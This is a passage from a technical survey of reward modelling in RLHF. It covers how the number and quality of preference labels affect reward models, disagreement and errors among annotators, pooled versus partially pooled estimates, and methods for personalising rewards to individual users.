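The labels limit the gain to 4.5 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and to 4.9 with 100,000. The formula also suggests a limit on how far to let a policy drift, because a KL divergence much above the logarithm of the number of comparisons increases the risk of overoptimisation without raising the maximum gain.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using best-of-N sampling and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a square-root curve and 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula for that model remains uncertain. For the larger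 models, √(log M) predicted significantly better. Growth was still slow when the researchers added enough noise that a third of the labels contradicted the gold ranking.

Because every prompt had 300 comparisons, the study varied the number of prompts along with the number of labels, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are unrelated, so a label gives information only about the two responses compared. Zhu and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that every label helps to score every response. Real reward models fall somewhere in between, depending on how well the features they start with let them generalise.

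Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of generalisation from preference data, *WorldPM*. They could not afford millions of annotations, so they used votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each question they drew two answers at random and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave about 15 million pairs. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters once on each pair and measured the loss on twelve sets of comparisons from other sources.

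The effect of more data depended on what the test measured:

- Three tests used polished answers with hidden flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a reply that missed the question. The loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
- Six tests had verifiable answers, in areas such as mathematics, programming and science. The loss of the 72-billion-parameter model fell on all of them. The 7-billion model improved on some and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.
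- Three tests measured the general preferences of crowd volunteers, trained annotators or GPT-4. The loss soon levelled off or even rose, whatever the size of the model.

The models' handling of length explains part of this pattern. Very early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of held-out forum pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy on the first group hardly changed, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. A reward model with few labels learns the rule that works most of the time, then uses most of the additional labels to learn the exceptions. A policy trained with the reward model too early would therefore learn to pad its answers.

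Relying less on length lowered the models' scores on two of the preference tests, because the crowd volunteers and GPT-4 often favoured longer answers. After Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three tests. More training data still did not improve the results, and they do not settle on a reason.

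More labels can teach a model people's tastes. Anthropic's reward models kept improving with more labels when the training and test labels came from the same pool of crowdworkers. WorldPM was trained on votes from forum users, who vote for reasons of their own, and tested on preferences from other judges. Fifteen million votes can show very precisely what StackExchange users like without showing what other people would choose.

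### Can a few thousand careful comparisons suffice?

Some developers argue that the quality of labels matters more than their number. Their best example is *HelpSteer2*, an NVIDIA dataset of only 10,681 pairs (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Reward models trained on it reached the top of the original RewardBench in June 2024, ahead of models trained on much larger datasets.

The dataset took many more ratings than it has pairs. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best, dropped annotators who often disagreed with the others, and removed about 10% of the remaining samples because the disagreement persisted. They and their vendor discarded about half of the annotations in total. Agreement on helpfulness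 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Three ratings on each of five attributes for 21,362 responses come to about 320,000 ratings in the finished dataset.

A comparison using the same starting model supports the case for label quality over quantity. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of four datasets, starting from Meta's open model Llama 3 70B. On RewardBench, the model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, and the one trained on data from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, scored 79.1%. Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, which are more than ten times as numerous as HelpSteer2's, produced a score of 73.9%. The original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, produced 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also contained responses from stronger models, so careful labelling may not explain the whole gap.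 Its advantage disappeared on a separate group of older preference tests, where it came last with 66.5% and Anthropic's data came first with 68.8%.

The starting model matters too. A 340-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0%, compared with 88.8% for Llama 3 70B. The paper also lists a result for Open Assistant data with Pythia, a much smaller and older model, which scored 70.0% compared with Llama's 79.1%. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 70B scored 76.0% without any HelpSteer2 labels, about two thirds of the way from guessing to 88.8%. This is only a rough guide to what the starting model contributes, because Meta had trained the chat version on millions of its own examples.

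WorldPM provides a more direct test. It fitted reward models to the roughly 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons usable for training, starting either from an ordinary language model or from the same model after training on the 15 million forum pairs. It then did the same with two larger datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter models, adjusted for style, first without and then with the forum training.

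| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Programming | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Polished but flawed answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Votes of Chatbot Arena visitors | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

Reward models trained on 7,000 careful comparisons from a better starting model scored higher on all four tests than those trained on 100,000 comparisons from the ordinary starting model. The better starting model generally helped less with 800,000 pairs, as expected if the forum data supplied knowledge that the larger dataset already contained. The datasets also differ in kind (GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels, for example), so differences between the columns do not reflect quantity alone. The gain on human votes was only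 about two points, so a strong starting model seems to reduce the number of labels needed to recognise a correct answer more than the number needed to learn what people like.

Developers who already have many labels can also try to improve their quality by discarding some. Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on Anthropic's data, computed the gap between the two responses' rewards in every pair, and retrained on the pairs with the largest gaps. They report that the benefit could match or outweigh the loss of data. To check whether larger gaps went with more agreement, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. It gave the same verdict every time on more than half of the pairs in the top fifth by gap, and on fewer than 40% in the bottom fifth. But they started with more than 100,000 pairs. With only a few thousand, the same filter could remove the few examples of an unusual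 kind of response. Whatever the size of the dataset, it removes close calls, including those on which people really disagree.

Developers must also choose between labelling old pairs again and labelling new ones. In the linear model, a second label on an old pair adds information only in a direction that the data already cover, while a label on a new pair can extend the coverage. If annotators' errors are random, a fixed budget usually yields more information when spent on many pairs labelled once. Repeated labels are worth the cost when developers need to find careless annotators or measure disagreement, as HelpSteer2 did.

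Careful labelling cannot make up for missing prompts. The HelpSteer2 team removed prompts in languages other than English and most prompts containing code, because their annotators could not judge the answers. When the team used PPO to train a policy against their Llama reward model, the policy's conversation score rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10, but its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell from 60% to 56%. The team suspects that the prompts included too few multiple-choice questions to keep the policy from drifting on them. DPO on the same comparisons, without the reward model, raised the TruthfulQA score to 63%. A later dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), covers more tasks and languages.

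## Careless errors and real disagreement between annotators

Two annotators who see the same pair of responses often choose differently. One may have clicked the wrong button or skimmed an answer that needed checking, or both may have read carefully and want different things. A pooled reward model, which learns from everyone's labels without a record of who gave which, treats every conflict as random variation around one shared reward. How much harm this does depends on whether the conflict comes from carelessness or real disagreement.

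Slips are accidents that the annotator would correct on a second look. If annotators accidentally reverse a fraction e of their labels, a true preference rate of p appears in the data as

(1 − 2e) × p + e

If annotators accidentally choose the response they don't prefer 10% of the time (e = 10%), a response they prefer 88% of the time appears to be preferred 80% of the time, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.4 instead of 2. As long as these errors are equally common on every pair, they shrink the gaps but don't change the ranking.

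Differences in care have the same effect when careful and careless annotators label the same mix of pairs. If the careless annotators label most of the programming questions, reward gaps shrink more for programming than for other prompts, and the policy improves less at programming. Differences in expertise can do more damage. Annotators who cannot spot a false claim may prefer the more confident answer every time, and more of their labels only reinforce this error in the reward model.

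When annotators disagree because their values differ, there is no single correct ranking to recover. A reward model trained on their pooled labels learns a compromise that depends on the mix of annotators and may match nobody's view.

### One vote share, several explanations

Suppose response A's reward is 1 higher than B's for 70% of people and 3 lower for the other 30%. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average, but A gets more of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group picks A 73.1% of the time and the smaller group 4.7%, so A's share of the pooled votes is 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%. A reward model fitted to these votes puts A ahead by 0.10, and more labels would make that estimate more precise without correcting the ranking.

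Very different populations can produce the same vote share:

| Who the annotators are | Votes for A | Same person, asked twice, gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.10 | 52.6% | 50% |
| Eight in nine guess, the rest prefer A by 1 | 52.6% | 51% |
| 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 3 | 52.6% | 70% |

In all three cases, two different annotators agree half the time. To distinguish stable differences from guessing or indifference, researchers have to ask the same person again, after long enough for them to forget their first answer. Most preference datasets contain no such repeats.

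In a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers because they had no opinion on it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and recommends that developers check whether each annotator's answers hold steady by repeating some pairs in later sessions, rewording others and varying the order of the responses. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistent answers had not cancelled out. This does not prove that the remaining annotators were right, because the inconsistent ones may also have differed in their values.

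Consistency checks can miss disagreements caused by unclear instructions. One annotator may read "helpful" as "informative" and another may read it as "emotionally supportive", yet each may label consistently. Clearer instructions might resolve their disagreement, even though it looks like a difference in values.

### What pooled votes measure

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

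Borda count of A = average, over all possible responses B, of the probability that an annotator prefers A to B

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response's predicted wins rise with its score, so the response with more wins must have the higher score.

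With only two responses, the Borda count follows the majority. With more, the ranking of A and B can depend on which other responses people compare them with. If we add a response C that the larger group considers 5 points worse than B and the smaller group places halfway between A and B, people prefer B to C in 94% of comparisons and A to C in 75%. Everyone's preferences between A and B are unchanged, but the fitted model now ranks B first because B's average win rate against the other two responses is 71% and A's is 64%.

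Pooling is harmless when people's rewards vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response, because the Borda count and the average reward then give the same ranking. Random errors can meet these conditions, but differences in values usually don't, because people agree about some responses and disagree about others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

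They illustrate the danger with an imaginary assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled preferences teaches the assistant to omit the grant, which greatly harms the few who need the information.

Hidden context can exist even when the same person labels every pair. In Anthropic's data, it can be whether annotators judged a pair for helpfulness or for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both, then tested them on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4% and the combined model 25%.

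This does not prove that B should win in the 70/30 example. The average of −0.2 depends on one unit of reward meaning the same for everyone, and economists and philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can compare strengths of preference between people. The Bradley–Terry model does not resolve this, because a gap of 3 means only that someone picks B 95% of the time. A person with a mild but settled taste could do that, while someone who cares deeply might choose less consistently because they are distracted.

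Asking for ratings does not remove the difficulty. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had participants rate responses from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and they acknowledge that such ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are. Averaging ratings also gives people a reason to exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under the Borda count, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. Developers who pool labels still choose a voting rule, usually without discussing it.

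### Learning whom to trust

If annotators differ only in how carefully they judge, a model can learn whose labels deserve more weight. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep one reward for everybody but multiply the reward gap by a reliability factor s. The factor depends on the annotator's profile x, which covers such things as age, education and familiarity with language models:

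P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(s(x) × (r(A) − r(B)))

When the reward gap is 1, an annotator with a factor of 2 picks A 88% of the time. A factor of 0.5 gives 62%, a factor of 0 gives 50%, and a factor of −1 gives 27%, so that last annotator tends to pick the worse response. If everyone's factor is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The reward is linear in fixed features, as in the previous section, and the factor is

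s(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x)

where ψ₀ and ψ are known functions of the profile and γ is a list of weights to learn. The known part ψ₀ is there because the labels depend only on the product of the factor and the gap. Without it, doubling every factor and halving every gap would change no prediction. Reversing the sign of both would change none either, yet it would turn the best response into the worst. The condition for identifiability is therefore that ψ₀ is not zero for everyone. It must also be something that the learned part cannot imitate, or the ambiguity returns.

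The reward weights and γ are hard to fit together because the loss is convex in each when the other is fixed, but not in both jointly. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore alternate, taking one gradient step on the reward weights in each round and then one on γ using the new reward. The reward step multiplies each label's contribution to the gradient by its annotator's factor, so labels from people who guess hardly count and labels from contrary people count in reverse. The researchers prove that the estimation error with n labels again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the starting point is close enough to the truth and the data are varied enough.

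They also derive a 95% confidence interval for the reward of a response with features φ:

estimated reward ± 1.96 × √(φᵀSφ / n)

The matrix S, like Σ⁻¹ in the previous section, is large in directions that the labelled comparisons cover poorly. It also includes the uncertainty from estimating the reliability factors, which can only widen the interval.

In simulations with five unknown weights, the intervals for a response's reward contained the true value in 92% to 94% of trials with 200 labels, and in about 95% with 600. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the results confirm the mathematics but cannot show that people follow the model.

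Liu, Lu and Sun then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. The estimated factor was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models than for the baseline familiarity group. Fluent English added only 0.01. In one example, the estimated rewards of two film reviews were 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval for the gap ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the labels did not show which was better. That interval is probably too wide, because the researchers added the variances of the two rewards as if their errors were independent. Both rewards use the same estimated weights, so part of the error cancels in the gap. The researchers also used the lower ends of such intervals to choose among responses, which a later section covers.

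The model cannot represent two careful groups with different values. In the 70/30 example, it can fit the pair A and B perfectly by giving the larger group a factor of 1 and the smaller group a factor of −3. But Liu, Lu and Sun interpret factors of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour, so the more decisive group would be misread as unreliable or hostile. If both groups also prefer the same response by 1 in a second pair, fitting that pair requires equal factors, which the first pair rules out. Because all annotators share one reward, the model can only give each of them the same ranking of all responses, its exact reverse or no preference at all.

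For the same reason, the PRISM estimates do not show that older people judge more carefully, since their tastes may be closer to the shared reward. Telling the two explanations apart requires either repeated labels or a model that allows different rewards for different people. The next section covers such models.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had labelled every pair. Annotators took opposite sides on 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% of the 12,000 pairs in the full HelpSteer2 data. These figures leave out pairs on which every preference was slight. On 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. The published version of HelpSteer2 excludes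 the most divided pairs.

The researchers read samples of the divided pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to 14% and 24%. A pair could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately on which causes applied. A difference in length does not prove that length decided anyone's choice. Still, most of the disagreements had a plausible explanation other than carelessness, and many concerned style rather than moral or political values.

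Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models left a similar gap between two responses' scores whether annotators agreed or were divided on which was better. With the Bradley–Terry models, a strongly divided pair had a smaller gap than an undivided one only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Training on every annotator's label should in principle bring the gap for a divided pair near zero, but it did no better than training on the majority vote. A policy trained on these scores would therefore learn to favour one side just as firmly when people are divided as when they agree.

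PRISM covers topics on which people are likely to disagree more. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked participants to hold some conversations about their values, some about controversial subjects and some about anything they liked. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer.

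The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Even the model that Americans chose most often was their favourite only 45% of the time when it competed with three others drawn at random. The US population tended to be less satisfied with a model chosen by the ratings of 100 American men than with one chosen by the ratings of a representative sample of 100 Americans.

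These results show that the choice of annotators matters, but they do not measure how much people's values differ. Participants wrote their own prompts, so almost no two people judged the same responses, and part of the variation comes from different topics or inconsistent ratings.

The *Community Alignment* project later found that ordinary preference data can also hide disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday requests, and the researchers had written some of the responses to express opposing values. For example, one response to a bereaved user might appeal to religious faith and another might offer secular comfort. People in every country varied widely in which values they preferred.

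The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models. Almost all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers sampled from the same model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security. Annotators cannot show that they prefer religious comfort if every response is secular. This is again a problem of coverage. A dataset can show high agreement because its paired responses do not differ on the values people disagree about.

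Zhang, Milli and colleagues raised the share of response sets that included a traditional response from 15% to 60% by asking one model to write four responses representing diverse values. A model fine-tuned towards a chosen set of values on comparisons between such responses beat the original model 70% to 90% of the time, compared with about 50% after fine-tuning on ordinary samples. However, the same AI judge labelled the training pairs and scored the results. The team used this sampling method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how opinion splits on a single prompt. Because the responses were designed to differ more than usual, these splits do not measure the rate of disagreement in everyday use.

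Forced choices also create false disagreement, because two people who find both responses acceptable may choose differently when they have to pick one, and the reward model is then trained on that difference as if they disagreed. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. At least two responses had majority support on 79% of the 107 prompts. Chua and colleagues attribute this to coexisting cultural perspectives, but participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses independently and at random at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80%. The result is better evidence that many responses are good enough than that cultural perspectives coexist.

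### Can a committee of reward models find the errors?

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, tried to find unreliable labels without asking the original annotators. They had eight highly ranked reward models score the pairs in Anthropic's dataset and counted how many agreed with each human label. All eight agreed with 37% of the labels, at most three agreed with 26%, and none agreed with 7%.

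Three new annotators then judged 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement. Unlike the original annotators, they could answer that both responses were good or both bad. Among the pairs on which no reward model supported the original label and the new majority also opposed it, the researchers attributed 64% to plain mistakes. In one, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities, but the original annotator preferred the answer that only suggested board games. If the same share of all labels that no model supported were mistakes, those mistakes would make up about 4.5% of the dataset, far less than the 26% with little or no support.

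By contrast, only 2% of the disagreements among the new annotators came from mistakes. Most came from subjective questions (28%), different criteria (29%) or different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%).

Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the data. They reversed the labels that no reward model supported and removed the harmlessness pairs with low support, in which both responses were often bad. According to an AI judge, a policy trained with DPO on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but the second figure comes from a cleaned test set without many of the labels that the reward models predicted poorly.

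If every model in a committee has learned the majority's view, the committee cannot distinguish mistakes from minority opinions. In the 70/30 example, it would always favour A and flag every label for B, which is 47.4% of all labels. Six in ten of those labels would come from people who really prefer B. Reversing them would remove the minority from the data and train the reward model to predict with certainty that A is better. Eight reward models give less protection than eight independent judges, because they often learn from overlapping datasets and can favour the same kinds of response. A check by three new annotators also helps only if some of them hold the minority view.

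A committee of reward models is safer when it is used to choose which labels to review. Yeh and colleagues suggest that annotators recheck a label when every model disagrees with it. An annotator who made a careless error will usually change the answer, while one with an unusual opinion will repeat it.

Labels that contradict themselves are easier to identify. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps different opinions about how bad the rejected response is. This rule does not address people who rank the two responses in opposite orders.

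### Labels given with limited attention

Even annotators who share the same values and take equal care can produce a misleading ranking. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split of votes has two possible meanings. The responses may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. A fluent answer with a subtle error is an example of the second kind. Xing's model is

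log(P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)) = default + attention × true gap

The true gap is the difference annotators would see between the two responses after careful thought. Attention is how much of that gap affects their choice, and the default covers influences such as presentation order or a familiar format. Attention varies between pairs of responses, whereas Liu, Lu and Sun's reliability factor varies between people.

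Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. C's weakness is obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A, perhaps because A and C are both long and technical. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But A's average win rate, or Borda count, is 60% and B's is 64%, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. This ranking is wrong even though the annotators have the same values.

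Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate the true reward gap between two responses from annotators' attention and defaults, because any set of rewards can fit the same votes if the defaults are free to vary. Low attention also increases the number of labels needed to tell which response is better. When the product of attention and the gap is small, that number grows with 1 / (attention² × gap²), so halving attention quadruples it. Spending more time on fewer pairs can then improve a reward model more than collecting many hurried labels.

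The evidence that this happens in preference data is still indirect. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena. If a single score for each model explained the results, the preferences around any loop of three or more models would cancel out, apart from sampling noise. Loops that did not cancel made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected from noise. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The effect was small and weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Voters with different values, or prompts that suit different models, could also have caused the effect.

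A laboratory experiment shows differences in sensitivity more directly, though with tilted bars rather than written responses. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the researchers knew the true gap every time. The effect of the same gap on choices varied sixfold between participants. Response times provided information that the choices did not, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms often record how long each decision takes, and Xing suggests releasing these times with the labels. They would need careful interpretation, since a quick choice between two long answers may mean that the better one was obvious or that the annotator did not read them.

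## Learning different preferences from few labels each

Training a separate reward model for each group of annotators would avoid the compromises that pooling produces. In the earlier example, where 70% of people mildly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B, each group would get a model that ranks A and B as that group does. But each model would learn from only its own group's labels, and when labels are scarce, the added random error can outweigh the benefit of separating the groups.

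### When splitting the labels pays

Suppose 400 people, 50 from each of eight groups, compare the same two responses once. Opinion is close to evenly divided, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25, and the standard errors of the reward gap are

all labels pooled: 1 / √(400 × 0.25) = 0.10

one group alone: 1 / √(50 × 0.25) = 0.28

The pooled estimate has less random error, but it is biased for any group whose true gap differs from the average. If the difference is δ, the expected squared error for that group is 0.10² + δ² = 0.01 + δ² with pooling and 0.28² = 0.08 without it. The group's own estimate is therefore better only if δ² exceeds 0.07, a difference of more than about 0.26. If people overall are split 50:50, the group would have to be split at least 57:43 for its own estimate to be better.

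With N labels in K equal groups, the threshold is √(4(K − 1)/N). Ten times as many labels would lower it to 0.08, so a 52:48 split would be enough. Dividing the original 400 labels among 40 groups would raise it to 0.62, or a 65:35 split. Whether a group is worth modelling separately also depends on the pair being compared, and it may be worthwhile on questions about religion but not arithmetic.

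### Partial pooling

Developers do not have to choose between the two estimates. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of them:

group's estimate = average gap + w × (group's own gap − average gap)

w = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the groups' true gaps. If it is 0.26, then w = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.08) = 0.47, and each group's estimate moves about halfway to the average. The typical error falls to 0.21, from 0.28 with either full pooling or separate estimates. The spread can be estimated from the data. If the eight estimated gaps have a variance of 0.15, and random error accounts for 0.08 of it, the squared spread is the remaining 0.07. With only eight groups, this estimate is rough.

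The fewer labels a group has, the closer its estimate stays to the average. If the average gap is 0.1 and the estimate from a group's own labels alone is 0.6, the partially pooled estimate is 0.14 with 5 labels, 0.33 with 50 and 0.55 with 500. Partial pooling reduces the overall error across groups, but it can hurt a small group with unusual tastes. If the true gap is 0.6, the group with 5 labels still gets an estimate close to everyone else's.

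Methods for individual users often work the same way. *VISTA* (2026) infers a person's values from a few survey answers. It starts from an estimate based on the population and penalises departures from it, which limits how far those answers can move the estimate.

### Demographic groups and learned groups

These calculations assume that someone has already sorted the annotators into groups. Age, gender and education are easy to record, but grouping by them helps only if people in the same group have similar preferences.

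In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographic details help a model predict individual people's ratings. They used five datasets in which about 2,600 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number for that person. For people in the training data, the demographic details improved predictions somewhat, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the details to the ID number made no further difference. For new people, the details gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The details had mainly helped with people whose combination of attributes was unique, which suggests that the model used those combinations to identify individuals.

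The model had the same design as a reward model, but its task was to rate single texts rather than compare responses. Demographic groups could also still differ on average despite this result. Suppose the average reward gaps of two equally large groups differ by 0.2, while individuals within each group vary with a standard deviation of 1. Group membership then explains only about 1% of the variation between people. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so splitting 400 labels between the two groups would give estimates no better than pooling them. Developers still have a reason to recruit annotators from many backgrounds, because in PRISM the ranking of language models changed with the raters' region.

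The usual reply is that a model can learn groups from how people label. The success of the identification numbers supports this, because they let the model learn each person's habits directly. But the annotators in these datasets gave an average of 56 ratings each, and few users of an assistant would answer that many questions. The methods below try to work with fewer by combining each person's answers with patterns learned from other people.

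### Mixtures of reward models

A mixture model assumes that each label comes from one of K unknown groups with different rewards. It predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k w_k(x) × σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B))

where w_k(x) is the weight of group k for prompt x. Training fits the rewards and weights together, using ordinary preference pairs that need not identify the annotators.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that when such groups exist, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data or flexibility can remove:

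average loss ≥ 2ρK × V + H

Here ρ is a lower limit on each group's share of the labels, and V is the variance between the groups' average preference probabilities. H is the loss that would remain if the model were given the group each label came from. Suppose one of two equal groups picks A 90% of the time and the other picks it 10%. A single model does best by predicting 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Including the group as an input would reduce the loss to 0.33. By the theorem, the difference is at least 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, and the actual difference is 0.37.

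A mixture alone does not remove this error, because its best prediction is also 50% when nothing about a label indicates which group it came from. Shen and colleagues therefore add a second stage that sets the weights from context, such as a user's instructions. For each labelled example, an algorithm called Hedge raises the weights of the rewards that predicted the choice well. In its simplest setting, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the reward gave to the actual choice, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If two rewards start with equal weights, and one gives each of a user's choices a probability of 80% while the other gives it 40%, their weights after three choices are 89% and 11%. A small network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and context.

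This stage used 50 examples with context for each attribute, such as helpfulness or verbosity. Shen and colleagues report that the complete method performed as well as fully supervised methods. But the different preferences in this test came from rating the same responses on different attributes. The result shows that a mixture can separate rating criteria, which is easier than discovering groups among real people.

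### Inferring a user from a few comparisons

People may not fall into a small number of groups. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead represents each user by a latent variable, which is a list of numbers. An encoder network estimates these numbers from a few of the user's comparisons, along with a measure of uncertainty. The reward model then uses the numbers as an extra input when it scores a response.

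The encoder and reward model train together to predict each user's choices. A penalty keeps the encoder's description of a user close to a standard starting distribution unless the user's answers justify moving it further. This has much the same effect as partial pooling.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who judged responses by different criteria and gave 2 to 8 answers each. When one user valued helpfulness and another valued honesty, a pooled reward model based on GPT-2 was right on 50% of comparisons and the new method on 75%. With four users, accuracy rose from 53% to 61%. The researchers had removed every pair on which all the users agreed, so the pooled model had little chance of beating 50% in the two-user test. The gain would be smaller on everyday data, where people often agree.

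The method can also fail in a way that overall accuracy may not reveal. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that when labels are sparse and the reward model is powerful, the model can learn to predict most choices from the text alone and ignore the latent variable that describes the user. It then works like a pooled model, and a new user's answers don't change its predictions.

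Kim and Kim detected this failure by reversing every choice a user had made. A working encoder gave the imaginary opposite user a mirror-image description, while a failed encoder gave both users the same description. On a simple dataset about favourite pets, the encoder failed with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but worked with a 3-billion-parameter one. To prevent the failure, they require mirror-image descriptions during training.

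### Shared base rewards

A simpler approach gives each user only a few adjustable weights. The user's reward is

r(x, y) = w₁ × φ₁(x, y) + … + w_J × φ_J(x, y)

where φ₁ to φ_J are base rewards that everyone shares. One might favour short answers and another a formal tone. Developers learn the base rewards from many people's labels and then keep them fixed, so a new user's answers have to determine only the J weights. In the linear theory of scarce labels, error depends on the number of features divided by the number of labels. Reducing 4,096 features to 6 weights would therefore cut the labels needed by a factor of nearly 700, other things being equal.

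*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) restricts each user's weights on the base rewards to positive values that add up to one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows any weights but penalises large ones. Its method, PReF, can therefore represent someone who dislikes what a base reward favours, which LoRe can do only if another base reward favours the opposite. PReF's penalty resembles partial pooling, but it pulls a user with few answers towards indifference instead of towards the average user. Neither method can learn a preference that no combination of the base rewards expresses, however many answers the user gives.

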